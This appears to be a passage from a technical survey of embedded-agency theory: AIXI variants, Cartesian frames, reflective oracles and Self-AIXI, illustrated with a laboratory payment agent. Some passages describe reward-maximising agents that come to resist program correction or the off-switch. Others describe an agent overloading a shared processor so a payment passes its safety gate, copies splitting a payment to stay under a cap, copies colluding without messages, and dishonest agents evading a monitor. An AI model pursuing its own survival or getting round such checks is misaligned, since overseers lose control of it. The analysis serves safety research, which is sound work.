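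For this to work, the percepts must show what the machine actually did, and the engineers must do their harmless tampering before giving the agent dangerous tools. Applying the proof to a real machine also assumes a very good approximation of AIXI. The variant may still not understand what it could gain from more computing power.

The variant also conflicts with safe interruptibility. An interruption changes the agent's actions from outside, just as a warm processor does. Rainbow ignored interruptions only because its program recorded the executed action, whereas Wyeth's variant relies on the action the agent would have chosen. An agent that learns in this way to protect its processor can also learn that an off-switch reduces its reward.

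#### Agents that can lose their program

Ring and Orseau reach a similar result by combining the delusion box with an environment that can rewrite the agent's code. In their simplest case, the environment either leaves the agent alone or replaces it with a trivial program that always gets zero reward. With the box, the original agent can give itself full reward at every step while its code is intact, so it can gain more only by keeping its code intact for longer. The best reinforcement-learning agent therefore behaves exactly like an agent whose sole purpose is to survive. It would have a reason to resist anyone who wanted to correct its program, even though its designers never gave it the goal of surviving.

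A faulty memory chip might change a few of the numbers in the laboratory agent's language model while the agent still handles most invoices normally, which would make the damage hard to notice. The formula for the probability of a history would then need a separate policy $\pi_k$ for each step, and the laboratory's 3,000 clean trials would be evidence about a policy that is no longer running. Comparing the program file with an approved copy would not reveal the damage if it is only in working memory.

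A monitor on the same server could fail in the same accident. The lack of reports would look like a lack of problems unless a second machine checked for a regular signal from the monitor and raised an alarm when the signal stopped.

### Computing power and memory as shared resources

If an agent's computation is separate from its environment, nothing the agent does can affect how much thinking it can do. Orseau and Ring (2012) reject this in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*. An agent can't have more memory or computing power than its environment provides, and any computation it performs changes that environment.

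A machine built to AIXI's specification would compute forever and never act. An earlier definition of intelligence by Stuart Russell avoids this by giving the agent a fixed slice of time, perhaps a hundredth of a second, and substituting a default action if the agent hasn't finished computing. But on a shared computer, the size of the slice can depend on what the agent has just done.

Suppose the laboratory's gate runs on the same processor as the agent and takes 2 seconds to check a payment. The agent starts reading ten enormous files, and the processor divides its time equally among the eleven jobs, so the check now takes 22 seconds. If an engineer has set the payment tool to go ahead after waiting 10 seconds, the payment of 4,200 euros goes through before the check finishes. The agent need not have intended to defeat the gate, and it had permission to read every file. A proof that the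 gate's rule is correct would not cover this failure, because the rule does not limit how long the check takes. Engineers can make the tool refuse the payment when time runs out, but an overloaded server would then block legitimate payments too.

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so software for long tasks often shortens or drops older material. If the laboratory agent read a very long contract, it could lose the instruction to ask before paying new suppliers. In the model where a policy responds to the whole history, that instruction would still be part of the agent's input. A monitor with the complete history might also wrongly assume that the agent still had the instruction.

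An agent can't avoid these problems by predicting its own use of resources exactly. As Demski and Garrabrant explain, a complete model of the world would include a complete model of the agent, which would be as large as the agent itself. The agent therefore has to use simplified models, none of which is exactly true, and some guarantees about Bayesian learning no longer apply. For example, the agent's beliefs may oscillate forever, and events that it considers 90 per cent likely may happen much less often. A monitor that requests help only when the agent reports low confidence therefore relies on numbers that may be badly wrong. Even reflective AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter consider an excellent approach to embedded agents, assumes unlimited computing power.

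### Environments that read or predict the agent

Under actions-only response, the environment's next percept depends on the history and the latest action. If something in the environment can read the agent's program, the policy becomes another input:

$$\nu(e_k \mid h_{<k}a_k) \quad\text{becomes}\quad \nu(e_k \mid h_{<k}a_k,\, \pi)$$

In an extreme example from Orseau and Ring, for any agent there is an environment that recognises its code, always gives it a reward of 0 and gives every other agent a reward of 1. So no reinforcement-learning agent can do as well as every other agent in all such environments, even in the long run. In practice, a fraudster with a copy of one agent's program could attack only that agent, even if another agent behaved identically in every test. Tests that don't include the fraudster wouldn't reveal this risk.

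Prediction can have the same effect without access to the code. Demski and Garrabrant describe someone who has to map the route of an unfinished road while the builders look at each map and deliberately build something else, so no map can be right. Publishing the laboratory's failure rate could change it in a similar way. If dishonest suppliers learned that the agent pays 30 per cent of invoices with a misplaced decimal point, they might send more such invoices.

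Demski and Garrabrant also point out that someone who predicts the agent well can steer it by choosing which predictions to reveal to it. Even random experiments can mislead the agent about what would happen if it took the same actions habitually. In their example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. One random theft might bring no penalty because nobody could have predicted it, but an applicant with a settled policy of stealing would not get the job.

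#### When the environment can rewrite the agent's memory

The environment gains even more power if it can change what the agent remembers. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring show that an agent can detect some of these changes. If it acts without randomness, it can recompute what it would have done at each step, and any recorded action that doesn't match proves that the record has been altered.

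A more careful forger can pass this check. Suppose the laboratory agent keeps its memory in a file. An attacker lets it work for ten steps, deletes the last five from the file, and changes the final remaining reply from "payment confirmed" to "payment refused". The agent then pays again. Every action left in the file is one the agent would have taken, so recomputing the actions doesn't expose the forgery. By repeating this, the attacker can make the number of forgeries grow in proportion to the running time.

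A trustworthy clock would expose this attack, because the file would contain too few steps. But an attacker who can predict the agent's actions can write a complete false history of the right length. Orseau and Ring argue that this can happen to a reinforcement-learning agent any number of times, because in some environments it stops exploring and becomes predictable, but only a limited number of times to a knowledge-seeking agent, because its actions stay unpredictable. Encryption doesn't solve the problem in general, because the agent can encrypt its memory only if the environment lets it write there.

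They also prove that an agent may need randomness. Suppose an environment with two actions resets the agent's memory to the same state after each of the first two steps. From the third step on, it gives a reward of 1 if the agent's action differs from its second action. Otherwise it gives 0 and resets the memory again. An agent without randomness always does the same thing in the same state, so it gets 0 forever, however intelligent it is. An agent that tosses a coin gets one half on average. Resetting the memory is enough to make an agent without randomness repeat itself, so the environment never has to read the agent's program.

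If the agent's choices are partly random, rerunning it may produce different actions even when nobody has touched the record, so a mismatch no longer proves forgery. The laboratory would need to log the random draws too, or keep its own copy of the history that neither the agent nor an attacker can alter. Even a secure copy shows only what the agent received, which may differ from what it remembers.

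### Can engineering make the model nearly true?

All models simplify, and a defender of the fixed channel could compare it to a frictionless surface in physics. Nobody has built one, but calculations that assume one are useful, and engineers can reduce friction.

Demski and Garrabrant object to AIXI because it leaves out some problems completely, so a better approximation of it would not solve them. They accept idealised models in general, and their objection is not that AIXI is impossible to run. One of the omitted problems arises when an agent knows its own program and has to choose between a 5-dollar and a 10-dollar note.

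Suppose an agent must choose between 5 dollars and 10 dollars. It searches for proofs about what each choice would earn, and takes the 5 if it finds a proof that this earns more. Otherwise it takes the 10. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so if the agent takes the 5, the statement "if I take the 10, I get nothing" is true. Löb's theorem, a result about systems that reason about their own proofs, implies that an agent with enough time will find a proof of this statement. It then takes the 5, which makes the statement true. More thinking time doesn't correct the mistake, and adding a little uncertainty often doesn't either.

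Language-model agents don't usually choose by searching for proofs, so this is weak evidence about how they will behave, though it is better evidence that the theory is incomplete. The engineering version of the defence is stronger, because the laboratory doesn't need a general theory if it can isolate its own agent well enough.

Ordinary digital electronics are an example of successful isolation. The voltages inside a digital chip quickly settle at high or low, so small disturbances rarely affect the result. Layzell's transistors had no such protection, and he deliberately let the search use unusual designs. A language model running on a standard processor can't rewire that processor into a radio receiver.

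Isolation can fail even when engineers are careful. Layzell's laboratory had high-quality power supplies and extensive filtering, but some of the circuits still depended on the soldering iron. Bird and Layzell also describe a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a chip intended for digital logic, which could distinguish two tones by exploiting a subtle analogue property of the chip. OpenAI's attempt to keep its agents apart also failed, in the attack on Hugging Face. That failure involved software rather than stray radio waves, but the list of possible contacts was again incomplete.

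An engineer who wants to rely on the model would have to verify a different claim for each part of the assumption.

| Part | What has to be true | Possible check | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed channel | Every route in or out is on the list, and the agent can't alter its sensors | Search for other routes, measure timing and power use, compare sensors with independent records | A route that nobody thought to look for |
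| Fixed program | The program in working memory is the approved one, on undamaged hardware | Compare the running program with an approved copy, from a separate machine | Damage between two checks |
| Separate computation | The agent's share of memory and processor time stays constant, and the monitor has its own | Overload the system deliberately and measure both | An unusual load that the test did not include |
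| Actions-only response | Nobody outside can read or predict the agent, or change its memory | Restrict access to the program and records, and log every attempt | Prediction from past behaviour |

The channel doesn't have to be perfect. The earlier bound $\varepsilon + T\delta$ allows a small error $\delta$ at each step, so a leak that changes probabilities by one in a billion may be harmless. However, the bound must hold for every history the agent can produce, including those in which it finds the leak and uses it repeatedly. Low average leakage in ordinary operation is therefore weak evidence that the bound holds. Layzell's search found radio waves that an engineer would have dismissed as noise, and a capable agent under pressure to score well may search just as persistently.

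How well the defence works therefore depends on the agent. For a chess program on a separate computer, an engineer can probably support all four claims well enough. For the laboratory agent, supporting the second and third claims mostly requires money, because separate machines and reserved computing power are available. The first is much harder to support, because the agent needs email and payments to be useful, and both connect it to people and systems that the laboratory doesn't control. The fourth may be impossible to support if the agent uses a commercial language model, because anyone can rent the same model and practise attacks on it before sending the laboratory an invoice.

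## Where to draw the line between agent and environment

An engineer has to decide where an agent ends before she can search for every route in and out of it. The standard textbook on reinforcement learning, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, treats anything the agent can't change arbitrarily as part of the environment. A robot's motors are therefore part of its environment, because the controller can send them a signal but can't change how they respond. The reward calculation is also part of the environment, even if it happens inside the robot's body, since an agent that could set its own reward would have no task left. Sutton and Barto add that the boundary can go in different places for different purposes.

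The rule works well for a robot but gives odd results for the laboratory agent. The payment tool is clearly outside the agent, because the agent chooses the amount but not how the tool works. But the agent also can't change its language model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training. Taken literally, the rule puts the weights in the environment, even though they largely determine the agent's decisions. The agent can rewrite its notes file, so the rule gives no reason to exclude the file from the agent.

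### One problem, two boundaries

Moving the boundary can change the theoretical conclusions about an agent, even if the agent behaves as before. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) starts with the example of programs that learn to play video games. They usually shrink the screen image before processing it, and a researcher can count this step as part of the agent or part of the environment. The program runs identically either way, but the best possible policy may differ, because an agent that receives the full image could use details that shrinking removes.

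Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations and only one action, which earns 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second. The learner can't tell the situations apart, and its only available estimate is that the action earns 0.5. A classical kind of guarantee says that it will earn at least

$$v^* - 2\sqrt{C(\epsilon + \epsilon_{\text{approx}})}$$

Here $v^*$ is the best achievable average reward, 0.5. $C$ measures how well the data cover the possible actions, and is 1 in this example. $\epsilon$ is the error from limited data, which we set to 0, and $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is the average squared error of the best available estimate.

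If we treat the blurring of the two situations as part of the environment, the learner faces one situation with a random reward. Its estimate of the average reward is exact, and the guarantee is 0.5. If we treat the blurring as part of the agent, there are two situations and the estimate is wrong by 0.5 in each, so $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is 0.25 and the guarantee falls to −0.5. The learner earns 0.5 on average either way, but the second guarantee is useless because no reward is below zero.

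Jiang proves other guarantees that don't depend on the boundary. A given policy's average reward doesn't depend on it either, because anyone can estimate that average by running the policy repeatedly. For the same reason, the laboratory's measured failure rate stays the same wherever the engineer draws the line. But a claim that the agent did as well as it could does depend on the boundary. Suppose a scanner blurs a digit and the agent pays the wrong amount. If the scanner is part of the environment, the agent may have made the best decision it could from a blurred image, but if the scanner is part of the agent, the agent misread a legible invoice.

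### Is agency itself a matter of choice?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that even whether something is an agent depends on the observer's choices.

1. An agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal.
2. Many systems have several plausible boundaries. When a person uses a stick, for example, we can count the stick as part of the person or not.
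3. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causes the observer includes in the model.
4. Whether it has a goal depends on what counts as a meaningful goal. We could say that a broken thermostat, stuck at 20 degrees, has the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees.
5. Whether it adapts depends on which changes count. A policy that always gives the same response to the same input is fixed in one sense, but its output still varies with its input.
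6. Whether a system is an agent therefore depends on these choices, which together make up a reference frame.

Abel and colleagues call the argument purely philosophical and offer no formal proof. Its weakest point is their claim that the choices are arbitrary. The premises show that several choices are often plausible, but some may still be better than others. For instance, describing the broken thermostat as pursuing a goal has no more predictive power than describing it as stuck. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, though they mention predictive power as one possible standard. Some systems, probably including people, may also count as agents in every sensible frame, and for those systems the choice of frame would make no practical difference.

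### Cartesian frames

A Cartesian frame describes one choice of boundary mathematically, so that it can be compared with others. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define it as a set $A$ of options for the agent, a set $E$ of options for the environment, and a function that gives the resulting world $a \cdot e$ for each pair. A world is a description of everything that happens, at whatever level of detail the modeller needs. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* describes a frame as a way of dividing the world into agent and environment rather than a basic feature of it.

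Suppose the engineer draws the boundary around the laboratory agent's language model alone. The program that runs the model is then part of the environment. The model proposes either making a payment or asking the manager a question, and the program either sends the proposal or holds it.

| | Program sends | Program holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Model proposes a payment** | supplier paid | payment held |
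| **Model proposes a question** | question sent | question held |

Let $W$ be the set of all four worlds and $S$ any subset of them. In slides with the same title, Garrabrant (2020) defines what the agent of a frame $C$ can ensure and prevent:

$$\text{Ensure}(C) = \{S \subseteq W : \exists a \in A\ \forall e \in E,\ a \cdot e \in S\}$$

$$\text{Prevent}(C) = \{S \subseteq W : \exists a \in A\ \forall e \in E,\ a \cdot e \notin S\}$$

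The agent can ensure $S$ if at least one row lies entirely inside $S$, and prevent $S$ if at least one row lies entirely outside it. It controls $S$ if it can do both. Here the model controls only what it proposes. It can prevent the payment by proposing a question, but it can't ensure the payment, because the program may hold it.

Now suppose the engineer moves the program inside the boundary. The agent then has four options, one for each combination of proposal and response, and the environment has only one. The matrix becomes a single column containing the same four worlds. The agent can now both ensure and prevent the payment, although nothing in the laboratory has changed. Garrabrant and colleagues call this move internalizing and its reverse externalizing. They call the model a subagent of the larger agent.

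Frames define observation by the agent's options, not by built-in inputs. An agent can observe a fact if, for any two of its options, it also has an option that matches the first when the fact is true and the second when it is false. In Garrabrant's example, someone who can't see the weather has two options, to carry an umbrella or not. If she can see the weather, she can also carry it only when it rains or only when it is sunny.

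An agent can never both observe and control the same fact, as long as the environment has at least one option. An observable fact is either true in a whole column or false in a whole column, whatever the agent does. If a fact is controllable, one row makes it true in every column and another makes it false in every column, so each column contains both values and the fact can't be observable. In the gridworld with the tomato plants, for example, an agent that can put a bucket on its head controls whether the plants look watered, so their appearance no longer counts as something it observes.

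Garrabrant also adds a column in which a meteor strikes before the agent exists. Every row contains the same meteor world, so the agent no longer controls anything, including whether it carries an umbrella. Assuming there is no meteor deletes the column and restores the agent's control. The laboratory's assurance case similarly assumes that the agent has no other route to the account, which deletes the columns where such a route exists. Deleting columns never shortens the list of things the agent can ensure, so a careless assumption can make an agent look safer than it is.

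Cartesian frames contain no probabilities, which Garrabrant and colleagues leave for later work. So an agent that "can't ensure" a payment might still succeed 999,999 times in a million.

### Four boundaries for a language-model agent

Language-model agents often have no obvious boundary. *AgentFlow* (2026), which analyses agent programs without running them, gives an example of two agents that share a stored memory. The first can search the web and hand its work over to the second, which can send email after someone approves it. The first agent could therefore get an email sent through the second, but an engineer who looked only at the first agent's tools might miss this.

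The laboratory could choose among at least four boundaries, each enclosing more than the one before. The choice affects what counts as self-modification, a change beyond ordinary learning that an agent's own actions cause to its program, goals or memory.

| Boundary | What counts as an action | What a monitor must record | What counts as self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Text the model outputs | All text going in and out, and the version of the model | Retraining that changes the weights |
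| Weights and the program that calls them | A tool call the program carries out | Tool calls and their results, and the versions of the model and program | Also changes to the program, such as removing an approval step |
| Weights, program and stored notes | A tool call that affects anything except the notes | Also every change to the notes, and who made it | Also notes that change the agent's instructions or goals |
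| A group of copies that exchange messages | Anything that leaves the group | Also messages between copies, and when each copy starts or stops | Also adding copies, or one copy changing another's program or instructions |

Suppose the agent writes in its notes, "No need to ask before paying new suppliers." If the boundary encloses only the weights, the note is text the model outputs, and a percept when the model reads it the next day. If the boundary also encloses the program, writing the note is an ordinary tool call. If it encloses the notes too, the agent has modified itself by changing its own instructions, so a rule against self-modification forbids this note only under the third boundary. Even then, a note that a supplier's invoices usually arrive on Mondays would probably be ordinary learning.

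The smallest boundary contains only the model's weights, which determine a probability for each possible next token. The software that randomly picks a token is outside this boundary, so the monitor has to log its picks separately.

The largest boundary, around the whole group of copies, matters when copies can divide work. A cap of 1,000 euros per agent per day would allow five copies to pay the misprinted 4,200-euro invoice by paying 840 euros each. The attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart also shows that a boundary around one copy can be too small. But a monitor that treats the group as one agent and records only what leaves the group will miss any planning between the copies.

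The laboratory can't always choose where to draw the line. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), a position paper, argues that today's software conventions will determine where authority, responsibility and records reside, and that engineers will find them hard to change later. For example, if an agent's software stores notes without recording who wrote them, a monitor may not be able to tell the agent's own notes from an attacker's.

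### Finding agents by experiment

Other researchers think experiments can reveal where the agents are. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent roughly as a system whose policy would change if its actions had different effects. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. Ice makes it slip in the opposite direction with probability 0.25, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right, and 0.3 if it chooses left. Experimenters could then put the cheese on the left with probability 0.9 and let the mouse learn this over many trials. If it switches to choosing left, its behaviour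 depends on the consequences.

Further experiments distinguish the mouse's goal from its means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, so reaching a particular square was only a means. Kenton and colleagues turn such tests into an algorithm and prove that it identifies decisions and goals correctly under five assumptions. One is that agents always choose optimally, but language-model agents don't. Another is that experimenters can change how every variable in the model responds to its causes, which would be difficult in a real laboratory.

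The test can still provide evidence about boundaries. If someone converts a heater into a cooler, its thermostat won't adapt, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. By this definition, the thermostat is an agent only when considered together with its design process. Similarly, a reinforcement-learning policy generally isn't an agent once training has ended, but the training process is. If the laboratory changed its payment tool to reject invoices without an order number, and its agent adapted the next day only when it had its notes, that would be a reason to count the notes as part of the agent.

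A badly drawn boundary can also lead to a false conclusion about safety. In one common design, an actor chooses actions using a critic's predictions of their rewards. A diagram that treats only the critic as an agent wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence its reward. The algorithm finds two agents in this system, but Kenton and colleagues also consider a less detailed description with one agent accurate.

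The algorithm can mistake agents that share a goal for a single agent. In a game where a human and a robot want the same outcome, it assigns all their decisions to one agent. It would probably merge copies of the laboratory agent for the same reason, so the laboratory can't yet use it to decide whether to treat them as one agent or several.

Kenton and colleagues also concede that the result depends on which variables the modeller includes, and Abel and colleagues cite this work to support their own argument. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the algorithm for finding an agent in the mouse example only when the model has separate variables for how each part works, even though the model without them is essentially the same. The paper instead proposes a continuous measure that doesn't need the extra variables.

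The remaining disagreement is about how much freedom the modeller has in drawing the line. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary. Kenton and colleagues want variables that represent things the modeller cares about and that an experimenter knows how to measure and change. Once the modeller has chosen the variables, the experiment determines where the line falls.

For assurance, the choice of boundary shouldn't be arbitrary, because leaving the notes or the other copies out of the model doesn't remove the risks they create. The laboratory can also make its claims less dependent on the boundary. In its assurance case, it claims that no payment above 1,000 euros will leave the account "on the agent's orders", but that phrase is ambiguous if one copy asks another to pay. It could instead claim that no such payment will leave the account without the manager's signature, which it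 can check against the bank's records without deciding what counts as the agent.

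## Theories that place the agent inside its environment

AIXI has hypotheses about its environment but none about itself. Several researchers have built theories of agents that also have beliefs about themselves. Most change AIXI as little as possible, while others abandon the division between agent and environment. The choice matters to an overseer because a proof can cover only what the theory represents.

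### Joint AIXI

Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program that receives the agent's actions and outputs percepts. The simplest change is to let each program output both the actions and the percepts. For the laboratory agent, one program might print "read invoice 17, invoice for 420 euros, pay 420 euros, payment confirmed". Wyeth and Hutter call the agent that plans with such hypotheses joint AIXI. A hypothesis can now describe a warm processor that turns questions into payments, because the same program produces both.

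The agent's own actions also become evidence. Let $w_i$ be the initial weight of hypothesis $\nu_i$, and $h$ the history so far. Once the agent takes action $a$, the weight becomes

$$w_i(ha) = \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\sum_j w_j\,\nu_j(ha)}$$

Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight, and the agent pays with probability 0.9 under the first and 0.3 under the second. After the agent pays, the weights become 0.75 and 0.25. If the first hypothesis also describes more honest suppliers, the agent now trusts suppliers more because of its own payment.

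Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this approach would fail. Wyeth and Hutter examined it in about the simplest environment possible, where the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same digit back. They show that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never fully learns the pattern, because its probability for the correct digit falls short of 1 by some fixed amount infinitely often. AIXI, by contrast, learns this environment easily because one of its hypotheses describes it exactly.

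Some programs stop printing, so the probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. If they are rescaled to add up to 1, which is called normalisation, the predictions of the next percept approach certainty in any deterministic environment, whatever the agent does. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to random environments, but the question is open.

The negative result is also limited, because its proof uses the worst possible sequence of actions, as if an opponent had chosen them, and no program can generate that sequence. Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case because joint AIXI's choices are harder to compute than any of its hypotheses. Joint AIXI might never choose those actions, so nobody knows whether it would fail when choosing its own. The positive result is more useful to an overseer because it shows that an agent's predictions can become accurate even if its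 decisions are terrible, though it doesn't establish how long this takes.

### A grain of truth

The process that generates joint AIXI's history is not among its hypotheses. Game theorists say that a learner has a *grain of truth* if its initial beliefs give the true process a positive probability. If a mixture $\xi$ gives the true process $\mu$ the weight $w$, then for every history $h$

$$\xi(h) \geq w\,\mu(h), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \log_2\frac{\mu(h)}{\xi(h)} \leq \log_2\frac{1}{w}$$

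The logarithm measures how much more the history surprises the learner than it would surprise someone who knew $\mu$ from the start. One bit is the surprise of a fair coin toss. If $\mu$ has a weight of 1/1,024, the learner's extra surprise is at most 10 bits over its whole life, so its predictions eventually become accurate.

This limits the total error but not when the errors occur. If the shortest program that describes the laboratory, its bank and its suppliers is a million bits long, a weighting like AIXI's allows a million bits of extra surprise, which is more than enough to permit a serious mistake on any particular day.

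A grain of truth is hard to achieve when several learners have beliefs about one another. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each player expects the other to cooperate until some unknown step, or until someone defects, and then always defect. The best response is a policy of the same kind, so both players have a grain of truth. But if they also consider "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer among the policies they consider.

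Adding the best response to the list doesn't solve the problem, because it changes the other player's beliefs and therefore the other player's best response, which may itself be missing from the list (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*). The players need a list that already contains the best responses to itself. AIXI's list lacks them, so two AIXIs that meet have no grain of truth about each other.

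### Reflective oracles

Suppose the laboratory's monitor has time to inspect either the payments or the emails each night, and a dishonest agent misuses one of them. The monitor wins if it inspects the one being misused. If each can read the other's program, neither can settle on a choice. When the agent chooses emails, the monitor inspects emails, so the agent switches to payments, and the cycle continues. If each program simulates the other, both run forever. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the same game, played with coins, to show that ordinary programs can't always predict each other.

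Their solution is a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same device. A query asks whether program $T$, given input $x$, outputs 1 with a probability above $p$. With $T^O$ for the program running with access to the oracle $O$, the oracle must satisfy

$$P(T^O(x)=1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=1$$

$$P(T^O(x)=0) > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=0$$

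In all other cases, such as when the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random. This allows it to handle a program $T$ that queries the oracle about whether $T$ will output 1 with a probability above one half, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability $q$, $T$ outputs 1 with probability $1-q$. The only consistent value is $q = 1/2$, because if $q$ were lower, $1-q$ would be above one half and the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, and if $q$ were higher, it would have to answer 0 every time.

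An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. If their utilities are $u(0)$ and $u(1)$, both between 0 and 1, the agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability $(u(1)-u(0)+1)/2$ and asks the oracle whether that probability exceeds one half. If paying (action 1) has utility 0.9 and asking the manager (action 0) has utility 0.6, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle must answer 1 and the agent pays. When the actions are equally good, the oracle may randomise. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents who choose this way play a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the inspection game, each side picks payments half the time and emails half the time.

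Reflective AIXI is a version of AIXI in which the agent and the programs in its hypotheses use the same reflective oracle. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that the agent's best policy can then run on the same kind of machine as its environments. The agent's hypotheses can therefore include environments that contain equally powerful agents, which gives it the grain of truth that AIXI lacks.

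Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, which means that a procedure can compute answers that eventually settle, though nobody can tell when. Their procedure answers the first $k$ queries approximately, checks the answers by running each program for $k$ steps, and then tries to extend them to one more query.

This theory lets an overseer prove results about agents that reason about their monitors. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that Bayesian players with suitable beliefs approach a Nash equilibrium when they repeatedly play a game whose rules they know. In the inspection game, a dishonest agent as clever as the monitor would therefore eventually escape detection about half the time. The overseer could use this figure to decide how many inspections to run.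 However, the result requires both sides to use the same oracle and start with suitable beliefs.

If the players don't know the rules, a Bayesian agent may avoid an action that looks dangerous and never discover that it is safe. Leike and colleagues address this problem with *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random from its beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true, so that it explores enough to learn. In a laboratory, this exploration could include actions that nobody can undo.

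### Self-AIXI

Reflective AIXI can have beliefs about agents like itself, but when it plans, it still assumes that it will choose every later action. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), describe an agent called Self-AIXI that predicts its own behaviour instead. It has one mixture, $\xi$, over environments and another, $\zeta$, over the policies it might be following. It updates $\zeta$ by observing its own actions, and chooses

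$$a_t = \arg\max_{a}\, Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_{<t}, a)$$

Here $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}$ is the discounted reward the agent expects if it takes action $a$ now and then behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. The agent optimises only the next action. As it observes itself choosing well, it learns to expect that it will choose well later, which makes its estimates more accurate.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI, assuming that one unusual action wouldn't lead to a situation that Self-AIXI handles much worse than usual. They expect the assumption to hold except in exotic cases. They tested a scaled-down version, which beat a comparable approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two others.

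Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that the assumption nearly amounts to the conclusion. In his example, an agent wants to get from one island to another. It is an excellent swimmer, but it isn't certain that it would choose to swim once in the water. Suppose reaching the other island is worth 1, staying is worth 0.5 and drowning is worth 0. If the agent thinks it would swim with probability 0.4, jumping in is worth only 0.4, so it stays and never finds out that it would have swum.

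The same doubt can be useful, because an agent that trusts itself to follow its plans can't foresee a fault that takes over its actions. Wyeth describes a variant called self-reflective AIXI, which combines joint prediction, a reflective oracle and one-step choices. This agent could learn that a warm processor corrupts its actions, and avoid the heat. Wyeth thinks an agent probably can't avoid a trade-off between planning for such faults and trusting itself. He tried to prove that enough self-trust leads to nearly optimal behaviour, but he has since marked the proof as broken.

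Self-AIXI also needs a grain of truth about itself, meaning that its actual policy must be among those in $\zeta$. Catt and colleagues did not construct such a set of policies, but Wyeth and colleagues later did, using reflective oracles. When this condition holds, an overseer could prove that the agent's predictions of its own behaviour become accurate in the situations it reaches. The island example shows why the guarantee doesn't extend to situations the agent avoids.

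### Beliefs about whole universes

Meulemans and colleagues go further by having the agent predict itself and its environment together. Each hypothesis, called a *universe*, assigns probabilities to entire histories, including the agent's actions. The mixture of universes, $\rho$, supplies both a self-model, $\rho(a_t \mid h_{<t})$, and an environment model, $\rho(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$. As in joint AIXI, the agent's actions are evidence about which universe it is in. Meulemans and colleagues focus on the consequences for agents that resemble one another.

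Suppose two laboratories run copies of the same agent, and each copy must decide whether to share its data. If both share, each gets 3 points, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one shares, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. The agent considers two universes equally likely. In the first, each copy shares with probability 0.9, and in the second, with probability 0.1.

If the agent shares, the first universe's weight rises to 0.9, and the probability that the other copy shares becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it doesn't share, this probability is 0.18.

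| | Value of sharing | Value of not sharing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent treats its choice as evidence about the copy | 0.82 × 3 = 2.46 | 0.18 × 4 + 0.82 × 1 = 1.54 |
| The agent ignores this evidence | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 |

The first kind of reasoning, *evidential decision theory*, leads the agent to share. Under the second, *causal decision theory*, the agent counts only what its action causes, so it does not share. Philosophers disagree about which is right. Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential version partly because it can lead to cooperation and partly because current AI models estimate the kind of conditional probability it uses.

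Meulemans and colleagues also show that a preference for simple universes always creates some link between the agent and its environment. A universe with two similar agents is easier to describe than one with two unrelated agents, because the description can reuse the part they share. To give the agent a grain of truth, they extend reflective oracles to whole universes. They also prove that an alternative exists, the *reflective universal inductor*, a predictor that can reason about universes containing agents that use the same predictor.

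When their beliefs contain a grain of truth, such agents approach a state in which each one's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. This is a mixed result for an overseer, because copies can cooperate without exchanging messages, and blocking their communication may not prevent them from colluding. If the laboratory's agent and monitor ran on the same model, the agent's decision to misuse a payment could be evidence that the monitor would let the payment through.

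### Space-time embedded intelligence

Orseau and Ring move the whole agent into the environment in two steps. First, they place its program and memory there. At each step, the current program proposes its next version, and the environment returns the version that will actually run. If the laboratory agent saved a change to its program and a faulty disk altered one line, the altered version would run the next day. The second step is to let the environment run the program too. The formula then no longer needs separate actions and percepts:

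$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1)$$

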